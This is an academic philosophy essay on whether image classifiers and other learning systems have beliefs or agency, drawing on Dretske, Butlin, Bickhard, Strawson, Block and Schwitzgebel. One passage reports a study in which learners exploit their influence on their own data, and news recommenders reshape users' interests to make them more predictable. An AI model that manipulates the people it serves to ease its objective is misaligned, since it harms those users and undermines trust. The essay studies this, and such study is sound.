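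Engineers can also train the network to follow the rule itself. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained language models to play 20 Questions by rewarding them for asking questions with a high expected information gain and for reaching the right answer within a few turns. After training, the models ask questions without an outside program to score them. Training more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters, but the gains for a model with 14 billion were small, at 4.2 percentage points for animals and 1.8 for plants. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of four comparisons and used less than a twenty-fifth of the computation per game. The smaller model also got better at seeking information in a medical diagnosis test that was not part of its training.

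That last result counts against the suspicion that the model had merely memorised good questions about animals. But success rates alone can't show that the model's uncertainty produces its questions. It might have learned to ask broad questions first and narrow ones later, which would work well in many settings. An intervention like the one on Othello-GPT could settle this by showing whether the model's next question changes to suit an altered set of remaining candidates.

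So it matters little whether the rule lies inside or outside the network, and more what else the questioning system can do with the answers. The learner with a pool of photographs uses the answers only to adjust its weights and pick the next photograph. We can predict every choice it makes from the rule that it requests the photograph with the highest entropy, without saying that it wants to know anything, so it fails Bennett's unity condition much as the thermostat does.

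The case for saying that the robot Adam has beliefs is stronger than the case for any pure classifier. Someone who knows which gene Adam's hypothesis is about can predict which strain it will grow, which nutrients it will add, and what result would count against the hypothesis. Describing Adam as having a hypothesis connects these facts in a way that a list of its movements does not. The case is still limited, because Adam's hypotheses have no use outside yeast experiments.

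Active learning therefore refutes the claim that machine learning systems cannot ask questions, but the argument never needed that claim. Active learning does not refute premise 3 for pure classifiers, because a system that chooses its next example is no longer a pure classifier. Still, the difference between the two kinds of system may be small. When the engineers finish labelling, they usually switch off the selection program and deploy the network with its weights frozen. The network's scores are the same as before, but they no longer lead to any questions.

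## Feedback: correcting an output and learning from consequences

Feedback is information about an output's result that returns to the system and changes it or its next output. Premise 2 requires a belief to be open to revision in response to feedback. A classifier gets plenty of feedback during training, but only of one kind. Once engineers freeze its weights, its scores no longer lead to corrections or questions.

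### The correct answer, a reward and the next input

Suppose a system labels a husky "wolf". An annotator can supply the correct answer, "dog". Or the system can receive a reward, a number rating its output. With ten possible labels, a reward of 0 indicates that "wolf" was wrong but not which of the other nine was right. The output can also affect the next input. If the label "wolf" keeps a pet door shut, the next photograph may show the husky scratching at it.

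| System | Gets the correct answer | Gets a reward | Outputs affect its next input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure classifier in training | Yes | No | No |
| Pure classifier in use | No | No | No |
| Active learner | Yes | No | Yes |
| Game-playing system in training | No | Yes | Yes |

An active learner influences which photograph comes next, but only the correct answers it is given change its weights. In uncertainty sampling, the learner is not trained to choose better photographs.

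### Dretske's conditions

Dretske thought that learning could turn a mere indicator into something like a belief. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his conditions for behaviour that thought governs:

1. Some type of internal state correlates with a feature of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain type of output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

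Stich explains the idea with a rat in a Skinner box, where pressing a bar brings food whenever a light is on. The rat has a perceptual state that indicates the light, but at first this state is not connected to pressing the bar. Training creates the connection because the state indicates the light. On Dretske's account, the state then has the function of indicating the light, so it represents that the light is on. Because it also shapes what the rat does, it is a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

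The third condition is meant to make what the state stands for relevant to the behaviour. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes, which explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Similarly, the rat's perceptual state triggers the press, and the state's past correlation with the light helps explain why it does so. Dretske can use this distinction to reply to Ramsey's complaint that detectors are only relays. Ramsey could still answer that the past correlation explains how the relay was installed, not what the relay does now.

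Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning and not from evolution or design. Butlin replies that otherwise simple artifacts and plants would count as agents. The scarlet gilia's flowers, for example, change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have some internal state that tracks the season. Butlin accepts that the learning requirement needs a fuller defence, but he grants it to Dretske because his own objection is about something else.

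### AlexNet meets the conditions but has no goal

AlexNet learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and this pattern raises the probability of the label "panda". Training preserved the weights that connect the pattern to the label because the pattern correlates with pandas. Butlin concludes that AlexNet satisfies all three of Dretske's conditions.

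This seems to give a direct argument that classifiers have beliefs. If the rat's state is a belief that the light is on, AlexNet's pattern should be a belief that there is a panda in the picture. Dretske could object that full belief requires an integrated set of such states, as he held about magnetic bacteria. AlexNet would then have at most a proto-belief.

Butlin thinks the example shows that Dretske's conditions are too weak for agency, because AlexNet pursues no goal. It has the function of classifying images, but a heart also has a function and is not an agent. Someone could accept this conclusion about agency and still hold that AlexNet has beliefs but never acts on them.

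On Butlin's own view, an agent must produce some of its outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. For the process to be sensitive in this way, information about how inputs lead to outputs, and outputs to further inputs, must influence it. It must also have the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode of interaction. AlexNet's training meets neither condition, because it only compares each output with the correct answer for that picture.

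### How DQN learns from later rewards

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN receives the pixels on the screen and chooses a joystick action, and its reward comes from the game score. Learning from the score is difficult because an action that scores nothing now may be necessary for scoring later.

DQN estimates a value for each action in each situation, written Q(*s*, *a*). This is the total reward the system can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on playing, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. After each action, the training program calculates the temporal-difference error:

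error = *R* + γQ(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, and γ is the discount, which gives later rewards less weight. Q(*s′*, *a′*) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and Q(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for the action just taken.

Suppose a program playing a game can fetch a key that opens a treasure chest. Fetching the key scores nothing, and the program currently estimates the value of doing so at 4. Once it has the key, its best action has an estimated value of 10. With a discount of 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. Fetching the key turned out better than estimated, so the program raises the estimate. If each update adds a tenth of the error, the new estimate is 4.5.

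Now suppose the player could instead pick up a coin, which scores 6 immediately but leads to no further reward. At first the system prefers the coin. But it sometimes tries other actions at random. If the value of having the key stays at 10, the estimate for fetching it passes 6 at the fifth update and keeps rising towards 9, so the system comes to prefer the key. It has learned to give up an immediate reward for a situation that its own action brings about, which is what Butlin means by instrumental behaviour.

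Other methods can produce the same preference. In Monte Carlo control, the system plays many complete games, records the total reward that followed each action, and averages the totals. It doesn't need to represent which situation an action leads to. Butlin still counts this as sensitivity to instrumental value because an action's effects on later situations influence the totals. He also counts systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings.

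### Hard cases for Butlin's account

An engineer could record the action a trained DQN chooses for each of a million game screens, then train a classifier to return the same actions. The copy might play just as well if connected to a joystick. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent. The instrumental value of fetching the key explains the labels in the training data, but the copy's learning process responded only to the labels.

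This distinguishes the two learning histories reasonably well, but it doesn't automatically apply to belief. Premise 1 concerns what a state does across situations. If the copy and the original respond alike in every situation, attributing a belief to one is exactly as predictive as attributing it to the other. Anyone who says that only the original has beliefs must claim, as Dretske does, that a state's history partly determines whether it is a belief.

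Engineers often freeze systems like DQN after training, just as they freeze classifiers. Butlin holds that a frozen DQN is still an agent, because its outputs result from the right kind of learning. On a rival view, only systems that can still learn are agents.

Defenders of premise 3 say that the corrections a classifier received in training no longer count. Butlin's verdict makes this harder to defend, because if past learning can make a frozen DQN an agent, it isn't obvious why past corrections can't help make a frozen classifier a believer. Defenders could reply that revision, unlike agency, is an ability the system must have now. People with severe amnesia may form no new long-term memories, yet they still change their minds during a conversation. A frozen system that kept and revised an estimate while playing a game would resemble them, but a frozen classifier that starts afresh with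 each picture would not.

In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among several options, like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It gets rewards, but its choices don't change the situation it faces. Butlin says systems built for such problems are not generally agents, because they don't need to use the effects of their outputs on later inputs. On his account, then, getting rewards is not enough for agency.

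His verdict seems a little harsh on the better bandit systems. Trying an unfamiliar machine may cost money now but improve every later choice, which looks like an action with instrumental value. It helps by changing what the system knows, not by changing the machines. This kind of exploration matters more to the question of belief than DQN's random moves, because it depends on what the system doesn't yet know.

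The most famous objection to any requirement about a system's history is swampman, an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman has learned nothing, so on Butlin's account it is not an agent at first, even if it walks home and makes dinner. Butlin accepts this. Davidson, who devised the example, similarly denied that the replica would have thoughts.

The argument from explanation leads to a different conclusion. An observer who credited swampman with the belief that there are eggs in the fridge could predict that he would open the fridge, offer someone an omelette and be surprised to find the shelf empty. By the standard of premise 1, this attribution is as useful as it would be for the original man. The argument that classifiers lack beliefs is stronger without a requirement about history, because it then depends only on what their states can do.

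### Whether reward produces more than a policy

Some critics think that the word "agent" already assumes too much. After training, only a reinforcement learner's policy remains, which maps inputs to outputs or to probabilities over outputs. A classifier also maps inputs to outputs. Researchers were calling reinforcement learners "agents" by 1995, long before deep learning, and not because they had found planning or goals inside neural networks.

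Butlin doesn't rely on the name, which the critics rightly say is no evidence. He identifies a difference between the training methods and explains why it matters to him. The objection is stronger against anyone who uses his account to infer what happens inside the network. Training by reward might produce a network that computes the consequences of its actions, or one that has a stored reaction to each kind of screen. Reward does leave more room for the first, because supervised learning dictates every output, while reward often arrives only after a long series of actions. Researchers have to examine a particular network to find out whether it computes consequences.

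Even a DQN that is an agent may lack beliefs. Its value of 9 for fetching the key combines how the game works with how desirable the result is. If the designers changed the rules so that opening the chest lost points, the key would still lead to the chest, but the system would keep fetching it until many new errors had lowered the estimate. A person who believed that the key opened the chest would keep that belief and leave the key alone as soon as she heard about the new rule. To attribute the belief to a machine, we would need a state that stays the same when the goal changes and then helps produce different actions.

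DQN's middle layers might contain something more like this, such as a record of where the key is. But engineers train DQN separately on each game, and it loses its ability to play one game when they train it on another, so any such state has a narrow range of uses. Butlin notes that having a goal in his sense differs from having a goal in mind, and from the goal-directed behaviour that psychologists contrast with habit.

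### Classifiers that change their own data

The image classifiers discussed so far do not affect later pictures, but classifiers that assess people often affect their later data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. They give the example of a bank that predicts whether applicants will default on a loan. If the model gives someone a high risk score, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), this happens whenever a prediction concerns people. If so, many classifiers in use are not pure classifiers, and premise 3 is not true of them by definition.

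Perdomo and colleagues' simplest example, adapted here with illustrative numbers, shows what happens when the bank retrains its model. Half the applicants are high-risk and half are low-risk. If every applicant got a score of 0.5, 70% of the high-risk group would default. Each increase of 0.1 in that group's score raises its default rate by two percentage points. The low-risk group is a mirror image, with 30% defaulting at a score of 0.5, so the average squared error is the same for both groups.

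| Model | Score for the high-risk group | Share of the group that defaults | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | 0.50 | 70% | 0.250 |
| Trained on the resulting data | 0.70 | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained once | 0.74 | 74.8% | 0.189 |
| Retrained many times | 0.75 | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest possible error | 0.83 | 76.7% | 0.183 |

After enough retraining, the model predicts that 75% of the group will default, and 75% do. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces would not change it. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if the data change only slightly when the model changes and the loss function meets certain conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of result to a wide class of algorithms that learn as data arrive. These algorithms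 can all reach stability without representing their own influence.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model receives never count against it. The bank's records match the score of 0.75 exactly, but the scores caused five of the 75 percentage points. Some performative predictions do lead to data that conflict with them. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, for example, drivers may switch to it and cause a jam. But the service's data alone don't show whether the prediction caused the jam.

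The model in the last row of the table has the lowest error even though it overstates the risk, predicting 83% when only 76.7% default. Its average error is lower because higher scores push the default rate further from an even split, which makes each applicant's outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning. Ordinary retraining doesn't search for this model because it treats the latest data as fixed and fits the scores to them.

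### Predictive policing

Predictive policing systems use records of past crime to direct where officers patrol. They usually score districts rather than individual inputs such as photographs, but they can create a similar loop. Officers find crimes in the districts they patrol, those crimes enter the records, and the system then sends more officers to the same districts.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn containing balls of two colours, one colour for each of two districts. Each day they draw a ball at random to decide where to send a single officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. They proved that if the districts' crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes to the second district every time. In a simulation based on drug use in Oakland,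 California, the district with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols but ended up with all of them.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the effect but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues correct for it by discarding some of the evidence that the system's own choices produced. Suppose two districts have the same crime rate, but officers spend 90% of their days in the first. They might find 90 crimes there and 10 in the second. If the system discards 90% of the crimes found in the first district and 10% of those found in the second, nine remain from each, and the comparison is fair again.

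The remedy uses information about the system's past outputs, which is a step towards learning from consequences. But the filter's designers had already worked out that patrols affect the records. The filter changes only the prediction model's inputs, so the model itself can stay the same.

Very simple statistics can also create a feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive systems with hot spots policing, an older method that sends officers where past crime was most concentrated. Both developed biased patterns through feedback. The predictive systems were fairer and more accurate over the simulated period, but their bias grew faster and in some cases led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods. If mapping past crimes is enough to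 create a loop, a loop is very weak evidence that a system has beliefs.

### When training starts to exploit the loop

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested when a learner would exploit its influence on its own data. In one experiment, the learner repeatedly predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would stop varying on the next round and become easy to predict. The learner could therefore accept a larger error now in return for smaller errors later.

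Ordinary gradient descent almost never led to this strategy. This supports Butlin's claim that AlexNet's learning method couldn't produce instrumental behaviour even if its outputs affected later inputs. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners run side by side and the program regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present accuracy. The measure of success was the same, but copying the best learners favoured those whose earlier outputs had made their later task easier.

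Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service. A small classifier predicted which type of article each user would click on, and the service displayed that type most prominently. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who disliked it used the service less. With population-based training, the classifiers became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. This shows that changing the training method can increase the effect, but the simulation was built so that recommendations would affect users, so it doesn't show how large the effect is on real services.

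On Butlin's account, these classifiers may be agents. Population-based training resembles Monte Carlo control because it favours outputs with good long-run results without representing how they come about. Krueger and colleagues also moved learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's successor benefited from its sacrifices. In the simple experiments, this nearly eliminated the behaviour, so the learners' strategy had depended on how their outputs affected their own later inputs, as Butlin requires. The technique did not work well in the news simulation.

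A classifier can have agency in this sense without registering that it is influencing anyone. Within a single run, each news classifier still adjusted its weights to predict clicks. The program that copied the successful classifiers compared their accuracy and had no estimate of how recommendations change people. We can explain the result by saying that selection favoured classifiers that made users more predictable. We can't predict anything further by adding that a classifier believed its recommendations would change users.

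The bank's model is an even clearer case. It gets feedback, because information about defaults returns and changes its weights, but that information arrives as correct answers. If an economic downturn had produced the same records, the training program would have made the same changes. The loop affects what the model learns without the model learning that the loop exists. Such a loop therefore shouldn't count towards the feedback requirement in premise 2 any more than ordinary supervised training does.

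### Bickhard on errors the system can detect

The philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard would go further and deny that these models represent anything for themselves. In *Interaction and Representation*, he argues that a representation must be capable of error that the system itself can detect. Otherwise only an outside observer can tell that the system is wrong, and the representation belongs to the observer.

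He thinks Dretske's appeal to history fails this test. Suppose a frog flicks its tongue at a pebble. On an account like Dretske's, the frog's state is in error because its history gave it the function of indicating flies. But the frog can't compare its present state with its learning or evolutionary history, so this kind of error could never guide what it does next.

Bickhard's alternative starts from what a system can do. One of the frog's internal states indicates that the frog can flick its tongue and that doing so will lead to the internal state that normally follows eating. If the frog flicks its tongue at a pebble and doesn't enter that state, the indication was false, and this failure occurs inside the frog, where it can change the frog's behaviour. The expected result has to be an internal state because otherwise the frog would already need a representation of flies, which would make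 the account circular. The frog therefore represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, not a fly as such.

Richer representations come from connected expectations. A child can interact with a toy block in many ways, such as looking at it, dropping it and chewing it, and each interaction indicates that the others are available. The whole set stays available when the child moves the block but not when someone burns it. Bickhard considers this the most basic way of representing an object, and it is similar to the systematic role in premise 1.

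Bickhard says that trained neural networks don't meet his standard. They sort input patterns, which can help a system work out which interactions are possible, but a network that only sorts doesn't represent anything as the source of its inputs. Like Ramsey's objection, this challenges only the concession that classifiers have representations.

His requirement is controversial as an account of representation. Dretske could reply that whether a state is wrong depends on the world, and that noticing the error is a further step. But the argument only needs the requirement to hold for belief, where it is more plausible if it isn't too strict. Someone may believe that a coin lost at sea landed heads up and never be able to check. She would still change her mind if a diver showed her a photograph of it lying tails up, so her belief is open to correction even if she is never corrected.

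Machines also rank differently under this requirement than they do for Butlin. While DQN is learning, its temporal-difference error comes close to what Bickhard requires. The system predicted 4, then estimated that what followed was worth 9, so it registered a mismatch without anyone supplying the right answer. Once engineers freeze the weights, the program no longer calculates that error. The frozen DQN is still an agent for Butlin, but it has lost its clearest way of detecting a mistake.

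Even during learning, the error contains little information about what the system got wrong. A reward of 0 followed by a situation worth 10 gives an error of 5, and so does a reward of 4.5 followed by a situation worth 5. A system that believed the key opened the chest would need to distinguish finding that the key doesn't open it from finding less treasure inside than expected.

Bickhard's account avoids the swampman problem. He holds that a process serves a function if it helps to keep the system going, as a flame's heat helps to keep the flame alight. The heart of a lion that had just popped into existence would therefore serve a function, even though the lion had no history. By the same reasoning, a replica could, from its first moments, have expectations that fail and detect the failure.

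The bank's records don't show the error that matters in its model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that deploy different models, observe how the data change, and use the results to decide which model to try next. The bank, for example, could give a random sample of high-risk applicants a score of 0.5 and the lower interest rate that goes with it. Only 70% of them would default, which would reveal the effect of the scores. Ordinary retraining would never lead to that experiment, because it fits the model to the existing records, which support a score of 0.75 for everyone in the group.

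## Whether something that never acts could have beliefs

The bank can run that experiment because it sets the interest rates. A person who cannot move can't run any experiment, yet we still take her to have beliefs. According to premise 2, the role of a belief includes serving as a hypothesis, prompting questions and changing in response to feedback. According to premise 1, it also includes action. If something could have beliefs without one of these, that part of the role is not strictly necessary, and a defender of classifiers can ask why its absence should count against a classifier.

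### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson invented the best-known example of believers that never act, the Weather Watchers. They are intelligent, sentient creatures, rooted to the ground of their planet and deeply interested in its weather. They have thoughts, emotions and an idea of objective space, but they can't behave in any way and have no disposition to. In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker report that the creatures can't perform mental acts either. Thoughts come to them, but they can't set out to think about something.

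Strawson used the story against the theory that desiring something means being disposed to act to get it. The story works at least as well against a similar theory of belief. Suppose a Watcher sees a black cloud in the west, expects rain and wonders whether it will arrive before dark. The cloud breaks up, which surprises her, and the next time she sees a similar cloud she is less sure that it will rain. One of her states has led her to expect rain, wonder when it would come and revise her expectations, all without her acting.

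Strawson says his creatures have beliefs, which assumes the point at issue. But the description of the black cloud episode doesn't mention belief, and it still seems right to say that the creature believed it would rain.

The Watcher has no outputs, so she gets no feedback in the sense used so far. She corrects her mistakes through ordinary observation instead. Premise 2 should therefore require a believer to revise its beliefs in light of evidence, of which feedback is one kind. Like a pure classifier, the Watcher also has no influence on what she sees next, so a lack of influence can't by itself stop a classifier from having beliefs.

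### Paralysis and amnesia

Some real people may be close to Strawson's creatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) mentions neurological injuries that remove a person's dispositions to act. Ordinary paralysis is less extreme. A fully paralysed woman who is awake might hear rain through an open window, infer that the floor is getting wet, expect the nurse to notice, and wonder why he is late. She can't close the window or call him, but she can still do things in her head, such as counting the minutes. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, regards such a person as an incapacitated agent. She is frustrated partly because her dispositions don't lead to actions.

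Dense amnesia removes a different part of the role. A man who can no longer form lasting memories can still act, infer, ask questions and revise a belief, but he can't retain the correction. Suppose he believes his sister lives in Leeds. When someone tells him she has moved to York, he is surprised, works out that his train journey will be longer, and asks when she moved. Ten minutes later he again believes she lives in Leeds.

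It is hard to deny that he has the belief about Leeds. Helton and Flores hold that believing requires a capacity to update, but they can accept this, since he does update for ten minutes. But suppose the ten minutes shrank until the news didn't affect even his next remark. He would still post letters and buy tickets to Leeds, and his belief would still best explain why he did both. We might hesitate a little to call it a "belief", but the case suggests that a state that is never revised can still be a belief if it does enough of the other things beliefs do.

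| | Draws inferences | Has expectations that can fail | Wonders | Acts | Keeps a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Watcher | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fully paralysed person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in thought | Yes |
| Person with dense amnesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For minutes |
| Pure classifier in use | No | At most within one pass | No | Only returns a label | No |

The Watcher, the paralysed woman and the man with amnesia each lack all or most of one part of the role but keep the others. They are good evidence against a version of premise 2 that requires every part. They give little support to the claim that the classifier has beliefs, because it lacks nearly all the parts. A more defensible premise would be that a belief must play enough of this role, with the exact amount left open.

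### Keeping action as a requirement

Someone who thinks belief requires a capacity for action can say that the Watchers have this capacity but something blocks it. Döring and Eker defend a similar view with the example of Wendy, a Watcher who longs for snow and dislikes rain. If Wendy could make herself imagine things, and thought that imagining snow would bring snow, she would imagine snow. It is false that she would imagine rain if she could and thought that doing so would bring rain. Her present attitudes make the first claim true and the second false, even though she can't make herself imagine anything. Döring and Eker conclude that she has a disposition to act, though she can never act on it.

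Almost anything has blocked capacities if we can imagine enough changes to it, so Milligan follows Strawson in ruling out changes that turn a thing into an agent. Without that rule, a heap of the chemicals that make up Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if someone first assembled it into Milligan. A classifier would likewise be disposed to let the dog in, because it would do so if someone first gave it a memory, a goal and a door it could open.

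We can reduce this problem by asking whether the system's current state determines what it would do if the obstacle were removed. If doctors repaired the paralysed woman's nerves, she would close the window because of what she already believes and wants. Nothing in the classifier determines whether a high "dog" score would open a pet door or set off a burglar alarm. Wendy is somewhere in between, because she would need a body she has never had, but her likes and dislikes already favour some actions over others.

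Another way to keep the requirement is to say that a believer must belong to a kind that acts. David Lewis argued similarly about pain. He imagined a madman whose pain makes him snap his fingers and think about mathematics, and said that the man is in pain because he is in the state that usually plays the role of pain in human beings. Likewise, the paralysed woman would have a belief because states like hers guide action in other people.

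This makes her beliefs depend on what other people are like, and it can't explain how the Watchers could have beliefs, since none of them acts. It also requires a rule for choosing which kind a system counts as a member of. An image classifier belongs both to the kind of image classifiers, which don't act, and to the kind of neural networks, some of which control robots. Defining the kind by biological function, as some theories of desire do, would raise the swampman problem again, because swampman has no history to give his states a function.

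Counting mental acts as acts would cover the paralysed woman, who can do arithmetic in her head, but not the Watchers. It may also cover less human thinking than one would expect. According to *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli 2017), Strawson later argued that relatively few mental events are actions, because we don't intentionally control which judgments and ideas our thinking produces. On this view, a man on a train who suddenly realises that he left the oven on has not acted, although the realisation may follow from several of his beliefs. If we widen "act" to include such events, the Watchers qualify, but the requirement then excludes almost nothing, since the layers of a network also pass results to one another.

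The remaining option is to deny that the Watchers have beliefs. Döring and Eker deny that the Watchers have desires. They think that nobody can desire something she is sure she can't help bring about, so they say that Wendy only wishes for snow. This reasoning doesn't extend to belief. As they point out, someone can believe that it would have been good if Mozart had lived into his late seventies, though she can do nothing about it. A critic who denies that the Watchers have beliefs needs some other reason, one that doesn't also imply that paralysed people have no beliefs.

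All these ways of keeping the requirement have serious drawbacks. It seems better to accept that a belief need not be able to guide action, as long as it plays enough of the other roles that beliefs play.

### Why Strawson excludes sorting machines

Strawson doesn't think the Watchers show that classifiers could have beliefs. He describes several machines that sort circles from squares. One has a round hole and a square hole, sized so that each shape falls only through its own. Another uses signals from a light sensor, which makes it a classifier with two labels. People can sort these shapes too, but Strawson counts only beings capable of experience as mental beings, so on his view the machines' sorting ability is not a mental ability.

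He says he is expounding an intuition here, not arguing for it. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, makes a similar complaint about Strawson's theory of desire. Roughley agrees that the example of the Watchers refutes the view that wanting is a disposition to act, but he sees little argument for Strawson's own claim that wanting is essentially connected with pleasure and displeasure, and refuting the first view doesn't establish that claim.

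The argument about classifiers does not depend on Strawson's intuition. Imagine a Watcher who has no experiences but who predicts rain, registers when it does not come, and predicts differently next time. Strawson would say she has no beliefs. But attributing beliefs to her would still explain why some of her inner states follow others, so the argument from explanation gives a reason to disagree with him. There is much less of this kind to explain in an image classifier, so it is a worse candidate for having beliefs than she is, whether or not Strawson is right about her.

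### Block's lookup-table machine

Whereas Strawson's creatures have a believer's inner life without the behaviour, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that behaves like a believer but lacks the right inner organisation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent.

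Block's machine holds typed conversations lasting up to, say, an hour. Its programmers have stored a sensible reply for every point that such a conversation could reach. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the judge types another remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with all three lines so far and again prints the next line, repeating this until the hour is up.

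Nobody could build the table, but Block's argument requires only that it be possible in principle. If a judge makes 20 remarks and could type any of 1,000 things each time, the table has to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth.

Suppose a judge mentions early on that her dog has died. Fifteen remarks later, she says she has stopped going to the park, and the machine replies that the walks must be hard without him. The machine seems to believe that the dog is dead, but its reply comes from one entry in the table, and the reply to any other remark would have come from a different entry. Changing one entry would change one reply in one conversation, whereas a friend of the judge who stopped believing that the dog was dead would say different things in many conversations.

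So far, a "state" could be either an item inside a system or a stable disposition, but whether Block's machine meets premise 1 depends on which is meant. Once the judge has mentioned the dog's death, the machine is disposed to reply accordingly however the conversation continues. The machine meets the premise if such a disposition is enough, but not if the same inner item has to help produce each reply.

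Dennett's test for real patterns supports attributing beliefs to the machine, since "it believes that her dog has died" is far shorter than the part of the table it summarises. But the programmers chose the sensible replies in that table, and their understanding explains the replies at least as well as a belief in the machine would. This gives some support to Block, because a correct attribution of belief should describe the machine and not just the people who filled in its table.

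*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine does lack intelligence, but that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner processes. One behavioural sign might be that the table runs out after an hour, a limit the programmers could extend but never remove. This difference alone seems too small to decide whether the machine has beliefs, because a person's conversation also ends eventually.

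An ordinary classifier lacks the inner life of the Watchers and can't hold a conversation as Block's machine does. Block's example is more relevant to systems that do behave like believers, because it gives a reason to check whether a single state underlies many of their responses.

### Schwitzgebel on in-between belief and belief*

Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions. Like other recent dispositionalist accounts, it includes private reactions as well as behaviour. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Fit with the cluster comes in degrees, and to believe something is to fit closely enough, much as being hot-tempered means fitting a typical pattern.

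Schwitzgebel allows that someone can have a belief without showing the usual pattern of behavior if there is an excuse. A man who won't mention the beer in his fridge because speaking would set off a bomb still believes it is there, since we expect the usual pattern to return once the bomb is gone. Physical incapacity is also an excuse, and Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* uses it to explain why people readily credit the Weather Watchers, who cannot act, with beliefs. This excuse doesn't apply to a classifier, because there is no obstacle whose removal would bring out the rest of the pattern.

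Many people match a cluster only in part. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, describes Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as professionals. But Daniel defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and his friendliness to a man clearing tables in a diner is forced and slightly condescending. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Daniel believes what he says or that he doesn't. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), he explains such cases as a gap between what people judge at a given moment and what they are generally disposed to do.

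The case for calling a classifier an in-between believer is weaker than the case for Daniel. He has dozens of the relevant dispositions and lacks dozens of others, while a classifier that returns "dog" has perhaps one. If that is enough to make it an in-between believer, then a great many simple devices are in-between believers too.

Schwitzgebel also thinks that a system without conscious experience could be an in-between believer at best. Since he expects disputes about machine consciousness to last, he proposes a second concept, belief*, which leaves experience out. A system has a belief* if it has the right dispositions to behave, together with inner dispositions that we can define in terms of behaviour. In his example, a robot nurse goes to the drawer where it left some pills, but someone has secretly moved them. The robot says they should be there, asks who took them, and starts to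 search. We can explain all of this by saying that it believed* the pills were in the drawer.

For systems that produce only text, Schwitzgebel requires roughly that the system:

- state the proposition when someone asks about it
- bring it up when it bears on other topics
- rarely deny it
- draw obvious conclusions from it
- keep to it unless new evidence counts against it

Block's machine would apparently qualify for an hour, because the mechanism behind the pattern doesn't matter to Schwitzgebel. A pure classifier meets an equivalent of the first requirement, since it returns "dog" whenever it receives the photograph. It also never contradicts itself about that photograph. But it handles no other topics to which the dog could be relevant, and it can't take in new evidence. It therefore seems to lack even belief*, which requires much less than belief.

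### Having a belief and being justified in attributing one

Premise 2 might mean that no state is a belief unless it has the role, or that nobody is justified in calling a state a belief without evidence that it has the role. Atheist Ethicist's blog post *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) illustrates the difference with a physical force that always appears with an equal and opposite one. Such a force might exist, but we would have no reason to think it did, since it would never affect anything we could observe. The post draws the same conclusion about the Weather Watchers' desires.

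The Watchers are a counterexample to any version of premise 2 that requires action for having beliefs, but not to one that requires it only for being justified in attributing them. An explorer who found the Watchers would see a field of motionless organisms and have no grounds for attributing beliefs to them. We credit them with beliefs only because Strawson tells us what goes on inside them. The paralysed woman's doctors, by contrast, have evidence from her earlier life, her brain and patients who have recovered.

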